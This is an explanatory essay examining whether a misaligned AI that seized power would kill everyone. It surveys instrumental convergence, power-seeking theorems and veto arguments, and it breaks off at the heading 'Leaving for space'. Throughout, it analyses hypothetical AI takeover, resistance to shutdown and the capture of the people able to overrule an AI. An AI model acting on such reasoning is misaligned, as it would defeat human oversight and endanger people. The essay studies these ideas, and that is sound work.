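# After an AI takeover: would the AI kill everyone, and is that the weakest step in the case for AI risk?

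## What does it mean to say that the hard part comes after takeover?

For more than a decade, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, even if nobody wants that outcome. Developers might train an AI system to do useful work but leave it with goals they did not intend, and the system might be capable enough to pursue those goals against human opposition. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its goals conflict seriously with what its developers intended. They say a system has a goal if it selects actions because they lead to some outcome, as a chess program selects moves that lead towards checkmate, whether or not it feels anything.

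Written out as a chain, the usual argument has six steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that surpass people in science, engineering, strategy and the other skills that bring power.
2. The systems have goals that reach well into the future.
3. The goals are misaligned.
4. The systems seek power, since power helps them reach the goals.
5. They succeed, and people lose control of the world.
6. Everyone dies.

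*The Problem* (2024) gives a more compact version. It is a position paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that was working on the subject long before the present AI boom. The paper makes four claims about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity: progress does not stop at the human level; a superintelligence would very probably behave in a goal-oriented way; its goals would very probably be the wrong ones; and building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The fourth claim combines three separate claims, that the superintelligence would try to take power, that it would succeed, and that people would die.

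The deaths need an argument of their own. Suppose that AI systems do gain control of the power grids, factories, armies and laboratories. They could then kill everyone. Whether they would is a further question, and the answer depends on what their goals are, what they build and how far people get in the way. Nobody falls into contradiction by accepting the first five steps and denying the sixth. In terms of probability:

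P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI takeover at 20%, but one thinks a takeover would have a 90% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 10%. Their estimates of the chance that an AI takes over and kills everyone are then 18% and 2%, which differ only because the two disagree about what happens after takeover.

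Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". His example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligence kills all humans by 2030 because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. But much of Kaveh's own objection is about logistics. He argues that hauling material around the globe takes years and that a worldwide attack is hard to prepare in secret. These are mainly doubts about whether an AI could take over, or how soon, so most of them no longer apply once the takeover is granted.

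"The hard part" can mean the step with the weakest support or the problem that people would find most difficult to solve. In the second sense, the hard part comes well before takeover. Researchers who worry about takeover usually say it is alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. After a takeover there is little left for people to solve, since by definition they no longer have the power to act on a solution. A problem can be hard to solve even when the evidence for it is strong, as when a doctor is certain of a diagnosis but has no treatment to offer. The rest of this report uses the first sense and asks whether the step from takeover to extinction has the weakest support, assuming the earlier steps hold, though a weakly supported step may still be true.

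### What counts as takeover, death and extinction

People who argue about this step often mean different things by its terms. In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave unusually exact definitions in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

Greenblatt defines an AI takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of the civilisations that began on Earth. The AIs must go egregiously against their developers' intentions, and no other human group can be controlling them. A dictator who rules the world through obedient AI therefore would not count. Greenblatt also excludes cases in which AIs gain their power by paying people for it, in deals the AIs largely keep, and cases in which emulated human minds, running on computers, hold an appreciable share of the power.

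Greenblatt's notion of death is wider than the ordinary one. If an AI rewired everybody's brain so that they heartily approved of it, he would count those people as dead, because they had been made extremely different without their informed consent. He also counts as death any change that the victim would consider about as bad as dying. Uploading, which means scanning a brain so that the person continues as software, counts as death if the person did not agree to it and would not accept it on reflection, but not if they upload willingly.

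Extinction, by contrast, is defined strictly. Every human in the universe, in this wide sense of "human", must die within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It would not count as extinction if people chose, with full information, to die out or to turn themselves into something very unlike humans. It also would not count if AI-run industry boiled the oceans while a few thousand people lived on in a sealed shelter. That would be mass death, the death of most people but not all. So the claim that extinction is unlikely does not imply that life after a takeover would be anything like ordinary life.

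Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Greenblatt expects any takeover to cause this, whatever the death toll, and probably to make the future much worse than it might have been. He adds that some fates other than death could be as bad or worse.

The phrase "after takeover" is loose about timing. Whether the AI would kill everyone is the last step in the argument, but some of the killing could happen before the takeover is complete. An AI might kill large numbers of people to gain power or to keep it, and Greenblatt counts those deaths together with the ones that follow from whatever it builds later.

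*How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that an AI that killed everyone at once, with no further plan, would soon lose the power stations and data centres that people run for it. Unless its goals were very strange, it would have reason to wait until machines could do that work. What it would do with people once it no longer needed them remains an open question.

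### Goals, means and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. A student saving for a train ticket to see her mother has the visit as her final goal and the money as an instrumental one, so she can stop saving if a friend offers her a lift. An agent can drop an instrumental goal whenever an easier means would work as well. This matters for extinction because hardly anyone in this debate thinks killing people would be an AI's final goal. If killing is only a means, its appeal depends on how easily the AI could achieve its final goal in other ways.

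The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not fix its final goals. In his well-known illustration, a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible. As O'Connell (2026) retells it in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, the AI could end up converting all available matter, including every living thing, into paper clips or the machinery for making them. The AI may understand perfectly well that its owners would be horrified, but its goal gives it no reason to care.

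O'Connell found the example fascinating but was not persuaded. It is deliberately absurd and illustrates only that such a combination is possible. The orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligence that cares about paper clips and for one that cares about people. It doesn't establish how likely either is, so it cannot support the last step of the chain alone. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, holds that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If the orthogonality thesis is right, that does not follow from intelligence alone. A good confidence trickster understands exactly what his victims care about and uses it against them. Franzen could still be right for some other reason, such as how developers train these systems, but he would need to argue for that reason separately.

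Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same means. One AI has the goal of proving theorems, another of curing a disease, a third of making paper clips. All three need electricity and computers, and none of them gets far if someone switches it off. So each has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever it is ultimately for. (How far this holds as a matter of mathematics is a separate question, and a contested one.)

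The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that scenarios like the paper-clip one confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家 in *Harvard psychologist: playing up "AI doomsday" does not help to meet the risks* (2026), a Chinese news report on his open letter to Scott Alexander. He is right about final goals, and the orthogonality thesis makes much the same point, that intelligence does not bring a desire to rule. Those who fear takeover reply that an AI with no desire to dominate could still seek control because it is useful for some other large ambition.

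Even if AIs with different goals would all seek resources and safety, they would not necessarily all kill people. The usual argument for that further step is an analogy. In the version in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), a construction crew finds an ant hill where a skyscraper is to go up, and kicks it over without hating ants. To fit the analogy, an AI must want the space or resources that humans use, and must care less about humans than about the effort of working around them. Most of the serious disagreement over whether an AI would kill everyone after a takeover is about one of these two conditions.

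### The dispute of September 2026

This question spread from specialists to the general public after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and accused both AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a follow-up reported in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

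Hubinger's figure covers the whole chain. If AI could kill everyone only by taking over, and half of all takeovers ended in extinction, then a probability of extinction above 10% would require a probability of takeover above 20%. His remark about the missing plan concerns an earlier step, and the difficulty of that step rather than the support for it. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, was less exact about the outcome. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes him as saying that the technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". If permanent disempowerment is one of the similarly bad outcomes, his claim hardly depends on the last step, because takeover is enough.

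Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", a remark that Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports with some dismay. Many of the press replies went directly to the question of whether AI would kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that such forecasts are closer to prophecies, and that they all rest on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He has a point, since nobody has ever observed an AI takeover, but optimistic forecasts rest on untestable assumptions too. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues had studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction, and found that all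 three require human action. That finding has little bearing on a world in which AI already holds power.

Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported Coxon's own admission that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Others asked about motive. PJ Media, a conservative site, put the question to chatbots in *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026), and all of them brought up instrumental convergence. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had already told one user that it had no wish to kill people, then called extinction "the optimal path" when asked to be "super harsh" with its own answer. A chatbot that produces both answers on request is poor evidence for either, since its training text includes the same arguments that people have read.

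Writers disagree about what an AI would do with people once it had all the power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone by default. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, thinks an AI would probably spare many people, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources that even a faint motive to do so could be enough. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to kill people, since it could negotiate with them, deter them, make itself impossible to control or leave for a solar system full of matter and energy.

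Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists more than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them, most likely as a by-product of rapid industrial growth. He disagrees with them about whether the AI would have some small motive to keep people alive, and whether that motive would be enough. Kornetzke doubts that an AI with no such motive would end up killing people.

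## Is killing everyone a convergent goal?

A convergent goal is an instrumental goal that would serve most final goals in most situations. If killing everyone were one, people could predict that an AI would do it after a takeover without knowing what the AI wanted. *Instrumental convergence*, a background article on the idea, illustrates this kind of inference with a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Someone who found the machine could conclude that technologically advanced aliens had built it before knowing what it did, because superconductors are useful for so many different jobs.

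The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro drew up the first well-known list of convergent goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected a sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system to improve itself, be rational, preserve its utility function (its internal measure of how well things are going), prevent counterfeit utility (high scores on that measure without the outcomes it is meant to track), protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He expected these tendencies to appear unless designers worked to prevent them. Nick Bostrom's list, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is similar: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make the agent's goal more likely to be realised "for a wide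 range of final goals and a wide range of situations" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

Neither list includes killing everyone. Omohundro comes closest, with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and gathers resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". That robot is reckless, but it need not intend to kill anyone.

Predicting extermination also takes more than showing that it meets Bostrom's definition. The definition covers anything that would improve the agent's chances of achieving its goal, but an AI would choose to kill everyone only if no other means served its goal better. So anyone who thinks extermination is convergent has to derive it from a goal already on the lists of convergent goals. Writers have done this in two ways, from acquiring resources and from preventing interference.

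### From resources or interference to extinction

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson set out both derivations in one argument in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). They ask how anyone could test the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction, but they don't say whether they believe it. They call the hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the rule in economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

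In outline, their argument is that people will always specify goals imperfectly, since nobody can define "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of fundamental physics. An AI with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can dismantle almost anything for resources. Humans depend on their bodies and their environment, so enough disruption kills them. They are also likely to object to disruption they could survive, which may give the AI a reason to kill them all first. A sufficiently powerful AI will get around restrictions on what it may do. It could act through people or institutions, build tools and successors that the restrictions don't cover, break the physical mechanisms that enforce them, or do something nobody foresaw.

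The two reasons for killing need different premises, so it helps to write them out separately. The resource argument, for an AI that has already taken over, goes like this:

1. The AI can always get more of what it wants by using more matter, energy or space.
2. People's bodies, farmland, water and air consist of things it could use, or lie in the way of things it could build.
3. Leaving people enough to live on would therefore cost it something.
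4. Its goal gives people no weight, so it has nothing to set against that cost.
5. Nobody can stop it.
6. So it takes what people need, and they die.

In this argument the AI pursues resources and people die as a side effect, as in the analogy of the ant hill and the skyscraper. If the argument works, extinction is a convergent outcome even though killing everyone isn't a convergent goal. The third premise holds that the AI would lose something by sparing people, and the argument works however small that loss is, provided that the fourth premise holds exactly and the AI gives people no weight. An agent that gives something no weight will destroy it for any gain, however small. If the AI gives people even slight weight, the size of the loss starts to matter.

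The interference argument is about deliberate killing:

1. People object to what the AI is doing, or may come to.
2. While they live, there is some chance that they will switch it off, change its goal or build a rival.
3. Any of these would leave its goal less fully achieved.
4. Killing everyone reduces that chance by more than any other measure would, and the extra safety is worth more to the AI than the extra cost and risk.
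5. Its goal gives people no weight.
6. So it kills them.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth premise. Before a takeover, people can interfere a great deal because they have armies, power switches and control of the data centres. Afterwards, by definition, the AI has effectively all the power. Killing everyone would then remove only the danger still posed by people who have already lost, and the AI must compare that with the danger that would remain if it disarmed and watched them instead.

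The claim that an AI would try to stop people changing its goal also has critics. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Roughly, it requires an agent to take the means to the ends it has, not to ends it has dropped. That seems right about an AI whose goals drift, but less persuasive about one that knows people will come to change its goal tomorrow. If it still wants paper clips today, it can foresee that the change will mean fewer of them.

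### What the theorems prove

The best-known formal result in this area is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates and extends it. The setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. The model has a finite list of possible states of the world, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

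To illustrate the theorem, suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, a robot that cares only about where it ends up does best by staying on.

The symmetry condition is that, after the states are relabeled, one choice includes a copy of everything the other offers. Here, being off leads to a single permanent fate. Staying on offers a matching permanent fate in room A, and also offers room B. The claim about "most" reward functions means that if you shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, the choice with more options is at least as good in at least half of the shuffled versions. This holds for any starting reward function. With 999 rooms instead of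 two, being off would be best in only one shuffle in a thousand. Turner also proved that such tendencies extend to many suboptimal ways of making decisions, and that they strengthen as the power at stake grows.

The theorem is about keeping options open and staying switched on. It applies to worlds with or without people, but nothing in it is specific to people. Drawing a conclusion about killing them requires working out which options killing would open and close.

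An AI already in control would have fewer options after killing everyone, because it could not bring people back, whereas if it spared them it could still kill them later. Setting aside any disadvantage of waiting, the counting argument that an AI will avoid being shut down, because staying on leaves it more options, therefore also favours keeping people alive for now. The argument favours killing them instead if they might shut the AI down, since that would remove many of its other options.

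A pessimist could instead count reward functions over complete arrangements of all the matter on Earth, but this count is very weak evidence about the AI that developers end up with. Living people appear in a vanishingly small share of those arrangements, so for most reward functions, in Turner's sense, the best final state has nobody in it. For the same reason, it has no paper clips or computers in it either. Most of these reward functions rank one disordered arrangement of matter above another, and developers who train an AI to write software or run a warehouse are not picking from them at random.

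Turner didn't claim to have shown that AI would cause human extinction. In his dissertation he estimated a probability of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, but said he would not lay out the full case there. He has since become more cautious about such arguments. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* he argues that nobody can predict bad outcomes from the space of possible plans without also making assumptions about how an AI tends to choose among them. Even if most plans for achieving a goal involved killing people, an AI whose training had led it to consider only ordinary business plans might never come across them.

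The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's claim using decision theory instead of Markov decision processes. He imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices it was more likely than chance to make. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, he found that the agent is biased towards preserving its desires, towards choices that leave it more choices later, and towards choices that leave less to luck. The last bias arises because the value of a gamble is an average of its possible results, and averages are seldom extreme, so the best of several options is more likely to be one with a sure result. He found no bias towards survival. In the published version, which Clark quotes, he writes that people should not give "better than even odds" to the agent acting to promote its own survival.

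The bias toward leaving less to luck gives an AI some reason to kill people, since they are unpredictable, though locking them up would also make them more predictable. The bias toward keeping more choices open later counts against killing, since death is irreversible. Gallow's results therefore give no general reason to expect extermination, and he thought they only weakly supported Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

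The philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the claim about power. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), he accepts that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but doubts that this helps much with prediction, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it is more useful for predicting what an agent would do if it had a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This strengthens the case that a very capable AI would try to take over, but it doesn't help predict what the AI would do to people afterwards, since it would by then have almost all the power that killing them could bring.

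David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised several arguments for existential risk from AI, is more sceptical still. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines how far Turner's theorem and others like it bear on that risk. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues more broadly that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes it in a strong enough form to show that AIs would disempower humanity. If he is right, the existing defences fall even further short of showing that AIs would kill everyone, since that requires a reason to kill in addition to everything disempowerment requires.

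Kovarik and colleagues argue that a theorem can test the argument for extinction only if its model includes the features the argument depends on. A model in which the moon stands still, for example, cannot test the claim that a rocket will miss the moon because the moon moves. A model for testing the extinction argument must represent people as things built out of smaller parts, because an action simply labelled "harm" would assume what the model is meant to explain. The AI must be able to take apart nearly anything in the model, some outcomes must stand for human extinction, and there must be at least one realistic way around restrictions. The modeller must also have tried to make the model resemble the real world. For a rigorous result, experts must then be able to work out the AI's best strategies and prove that they are the best.

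The last requirement is that the model be simple enough to solve, but each of the others makes it more complicated. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that nobody can meet them all with present methods, so the danger could be real even if science can't detect it. This seems right, and it means the lack of a theorem about extermination is only weak evidence against the danger, since nobody yet knows how to state such a theorem in a solvable model.

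### Three goals and three ways of treating people

Even without a theorem, a small example can show which assumptions matter. Suppose an AI has already taken over and gives people no weight. It can leave them free, contain them (keep them alive but unable to interfere) or kill them. Consider three such AIs with different goals. The first aims to prove as many theorems as it can. It is based on a machine imagined by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that turned the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. The second aims to make as many paper clips as possible. The third aims only to dig one railway tunnel, which takes a year, and doesn't care what happens afterward.

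The numbers that follow are invented:

- People use 1% of the available resources if the AI leaves them free, and 0.1% if it contains them.
- Each year, free people have a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the AI's project completely. For contained people the chance is one in a hundred million.
- An attempt to kill everyone has a one-in-100,000 chance of going wrong and wrecking the project. The other two treatments carry no such risk at the start.
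- The paper-clip and theorem projects last 10,000 years.

The number of paper clips an AI can make is proportional to its resources, so 1% fewer resources means 1% fewer paper clips. An AI that proves theorems gets diminishing returns, because the remaining theorems are harder to prove. Suppose each doubling of computing power lets it prove the same number of additional theorems, and it can double its computing power a hundred times before resources run out. The last 1% of resources then adds very few theorems. The table gives the share of the best possible result that each AI can expect.

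| The AI's final goal | Leave people free | Contain them | Kill them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paper clips as possible | 98.0% | 99.89% | 99.999% |
| As many theorems as possible | 99.0% | 99.989% | 99.999% |
| One railway tunnel | 99.9999% | 99.999999% | 99.999% |

The paper-clip AI and the theorem AI both rank killing everyone first, but the tunnel-digging AI ranks it last. It needs so few resources that the amount people use makes no difference to it, and people have hardly any time to interfere in a single year, so the riskiest thing it could do is start a war of extermination. It slightly prefers containing people to leaving them free, but the gain is about one in a million, and almost any trouble in setting up the containment would cancel it.

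In the table, the paper-clip maker and the theorem prover both choose to kill everyone, but for different reasons. The paper-clip maker does so mainly for the resources, since containing people would reduce its output by 0.1% through lost resources and by only 0.01% through the risk of interference. The theorem prover is barely affected by the lost resources and kills to prevent interference. If killing everyone had a one-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, instead of one in 100,000, the paper-clip maker would still narrowly prefer it, while the theorem prover would switch to containment. The paper-clip maker would also switch if the risk rose above about one in 900, or if it valued human survival as much as an extra 0.2% of paper clips.

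By the standards of Kovarik and colleagues, this table is not evidence about the real world, because killing appears in it only as an option with an assigned number. But the rankings for the two open-ended goals depend on differences of about a tenth of a percentage point or less. Anyone who says that an AI with such a goal would obviously kill everyone, or obviously wouldn't, is claiming to know differences that small in a large and unfamiliar situation.

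The tunnel example also makes bounded goals look safer than they are, because a bounded goal shortens the period of possible interference only if the AI is content to stop. An AI that wants the tunnel to stand forever would never finish, and one that wants to be as sure as possible that it dug the tunnel properly could keep checking it forever. In either case, people would again have thousands of years in which they might interfere, though the AI would still have little use for their resources.

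### Human override as a cost

Clark's paper, dated August 2026, gives the interference argument a more general form. He argues that an AI with harmless goals can still behave harmfully, contrary to a common reassurance, because people have a standing power to revoke or change its goal, which he calls the veto. The AI's expected loss from the veto is the chance that people will use it, multiplied by how much of the goal would be lost if they did. Whenever that product is above zero, the AI does better, other things equal, if people become less likely to use the veto.

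Clark says this holds for any goal if the AI treats the goal as settled, achieving it does not depend on the existence and welfare of the people with the veto, and the AI sees nothing useful in being corrected. The last condition may fail if the AI is unsure what it should be doing. It may then welcome being overruled, as a new employee may welcome a manager who catches mistakes. Clark accepts that, under certain conditions, such an AI does better by deferring to people. The argument also does not cover an AI designed to have no preference between some outcomes, which is how one proposal for safe shutdown would work.

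Clark lists four ways an AI might deal with the veto: removing the people who hold it, complying with them, making itself indispensable, or influencing them so that they never use it. His argument therefore doesn't single out killing. In his account, the AI chooses by comparing what it would have to give up for each option, and does nothing if none is worth it. He concedes that knowing the direction of the incentive without its size "yields an incentive, not a prediction", and says it is an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

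Clark's most original point is about AIs that do care about people. An AI whose goal is human welfare cannot achieve it by killing everybody. But it could take control of the few people who can overrule it, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total. If 800 people out of 8 billion hold the veto, harming all 800 reduces total welfare by one ten-millionth as much as doing the same harm to everyone. On Clark's assumptions, spreading the veto widely would deter the AI. If capturing the veto holders would let the AI achieve another 1% of its goal, at least 1% of the population, or 80 million people, would have to hold the veto. The calculation treats welfare as a simple sum over people and counts harm only to the people captured, leaving out how everyone else would feel about being ruled.

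So Clark mostly describes disempowerment. He compares this to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which a machine keeps people alive and supplied until they cannot manage without it. His argument does support the idea that an AI indifferent to people would have a motive to kill them, and the table above shows how that could work. But once the AI has taken over, people have already lost most of their veto, and killing them could remove only what is left.

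### Is the idea coherent at all?

Arepo, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, made a more sweeping attack in October 2026 in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026). He describes himself as a non-expert with perhaps 200 to 300 hours of recent study of technical AI safety. He argues that instrumental convergence belongs with other broad predictions that people made before they had any evidence, and that such predictions have a poor record. He thinks its definition has always been too vague to yield real predictions, and suspects that nobody can repair it. On the most charitable reading he can find, he says, it predicts AI behaviour badly. He also thinks people in AI safety keep relying on the idea without noticing, and criticises their use of it to interpret the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a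 test.

The complaint about vagueness is fair when the question is extermination. Bostrom uses the phrase "a wide range" twice in his definition but doesn't say how wide the range must be or which goals to count. In the table, two of the three goals favour killing. If we replaced the theorem prover with an AI that wants to build one bridge, only one of the three would, though nothing about AI would have changed. Anyone who says that killing is convergent needs to say which goals they are counting and how likely a real AI is to have each of them.

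"Incoherent" still seems too strong. Turner defined "most" exactly and proved something with it, and his definition isn't incoherent just because it fits trained AI systems poorly. Clark avoids the problem by pointing out, in reply to Gallow, that his own argument needs no distribution of goals, because shutting down an AI in the middle of a long task sets back the task, whatever it is. That supports the limited claim that people's power to intervene is a disadvantage for an AI, but not the claim that most AIs would kill everyone, which depends on how large the disadvantage is for each goal and what else the AI could do about it.

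### When extermination would be convergent

For an AI that has taken over, killing everyone becomes the best means to its goal if three conditions hold together.

The goal must be unbounded, meaning that the AI always gains from more resources, time or certainty, and so never reaches a point at which people's small share stops mattering. An AI that has taken over is more likely to meet this condition than AI systems in general, because an AI that wanted only to dig a tunnel would seldom seize the world first. Since the AIs that take over will tend to have large ambitions, the randomly drawn goals that Turner and Gallow both studied are a poor guide here.

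The goal must also give people no weight. That rules out an AI that cares slightly about human survival, or one whose goal requires living people. An AI that wanted to hear as many human voices as possible might treat people terribly, but it would keep them alive. Taking over shows that an AI was willing to override what people want, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI places no value on whether they live.

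Finally, killing people must serve the AI's goals better than every alternative, after counting the resources people use, the harm they might still do, the effort of killing them and the risk that the attempt goes wrong. The alternatives include leaving them alone, containing them, bargaining with them and building somewhere else. If the deaths are a by-product, the AI need not put any effort into killing. It only has to find that working around people would serve its goals less well than carrying on. For an AI that meets the first two conditions exactly, any disadvantage to working around people, however small, would be enough.

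## Would an AI in control have more interesting things to do?

Many people who hear that an AI might kill everyone after a takeover object that it would have better things to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answer this objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page of the book's online supplement, phrases it as "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?"

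The objection has some force, because an AI that ran the world could do almost anything, and people own nothing rare. Carbon, water, metals and sunlight are all far more plentiful off the Earth than on it. Killing eight billion people would be a big job, so anyone who predicts deliberate extermination has to explain why an AI would take the trouble. Humans dominate the planet, yet they hardly ever set out to exterminate another species, and the exceptions, such as the smallpox virus, mostly cause disease in people.

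That is a fair demand, but it has less force against the claim that the AI would kill people as a by-product. People also raise the objection for different reasons. They may think the AI would ignore people, leave for space, find people fascinating, alter its own reward instead of acting on the world, or lack the emotions that drive conquerors. Some of these reasons conflict, since an AI can't be fascinated by people and also find them too dull to notice.

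### Ignoring people as people ignore ants

Zeljko Svedic, a Croatian technology entrepreneur, argued in a 2015 blog post that a superintelligence would simply ignore the human race. He expected its goals to take it deep into the Arctic and then to the stars, according to a reply, World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015). The reply called his idea interesting but flawed, and said that he, like others who write about machines turning on humanity, treated the machine as a creature in its own right and forgot the engineers who designed it. A later post on the same blog, *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025), came close to Svedic's view. It said the most likely result of building a far superior mind is perhaps that it finds human rules idiotic, ignores people and decides to "retreat into a virtual universe of its own making".

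The 2015 complaint applies to the 2025 prediction. Whether an AI would find human rules idiotic, and whether it would care, depends on how its developers trained it. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't determine either.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks went into much of today's speech recognition, is the best-known defender of the neglect argument. In an interview published as BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that people are "smarter than the ants" but don't kill them for it, and that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. He thinks most beings are interested in those like themselves, because they can cooperate or compete with them. He therefore expects superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in each other, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs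 in other frogs. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he adds that people should fear those who have to fight them over shared goals, which makes other people their worst enemy.

But two creatures with different goals can still come into conflict if they need the same resources, which is the point of instrumental convergence. Loggers and orangutans, for example, both want the trees. Schmidhuber partly concedes this in the same interview when he accepts that humans have exterminated many species by accident. He also cites frogs as creatures that do well alongside a cleverer species. There are many frogs, but biologists class about two in five amphibian species as threatened, and human use of their habitat is one of the main causes.

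So the insect analogy supports both sides. People feel nothing about ants, but they leave the ants in a meadow alone and kill the ones on a building site because they want the ground. The biophysicist Gregory Stock doesn't believe in AI doomsday scenarios, but in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026) he allows that within 200 years people might seem like ants to superintelligences, which could dispose of them "even inadvertently". He then asks how much anyone worries about destroying a hornet nest. But people destroy hornet nests on purpose, because hornets sting, so an AI that saw people as hornets would be acting on the interference argument rather than out of neglect.

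The building site analogy has a weakness that favours the optimists. Builders have crushed many ant hills without wiping out ants, because buildings cover only a small part of the land. For neglect to cause extinction and not just mass death, the AI's projects would have to make the whole planet uninhabitable, including the places it had no use for. Industrial expansion might do that, for example by overheating the Earth, but the analogy doesn't show that it would.

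An AI that retreated into a virtual universe would not necessarily leave people safe either. That universe would run on computers, which need electricity, cooling and space. If the AI wanted its universe to be as large and detailed as possible, it would have the same reason as Minsky's theorem-proving machine to turn the planet into computers.

An AI in control could run many copies of itself at once, so it could assign thousands of them to human affairs and hardly slow its other projects. *Is This the Singularity?* describes hundreds of agents working together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The idea that an AI would neglect people is appealing partly because it's easy to picture the AI as one busy person, like a professor too absorbed in a problem to notice the ants on her windowsill. Copies could also be assigned to protect people. A commenter on Soares's *But why would the AI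 kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that several superintelligent guards for each living person would use little energy compared with that person's body. A lack of attention is therefore no reason to expect an AI to neglect people or kill them.

The neglect argument also assumes that an AI would get bored. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the book's supplement, describes a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible cheesecake once. When new recipes stop being meaningfully better, it turns the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. It valued variety only as a way to find better cheesecake, so it has no reason to keep experimenting once it has nothing left to learn. A human would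 find this unbearable, but the AI would have no reason to stop. It also wouldn't leave people alone for being uninteresting if it could turn them into cheesecake.

### Leaving for space

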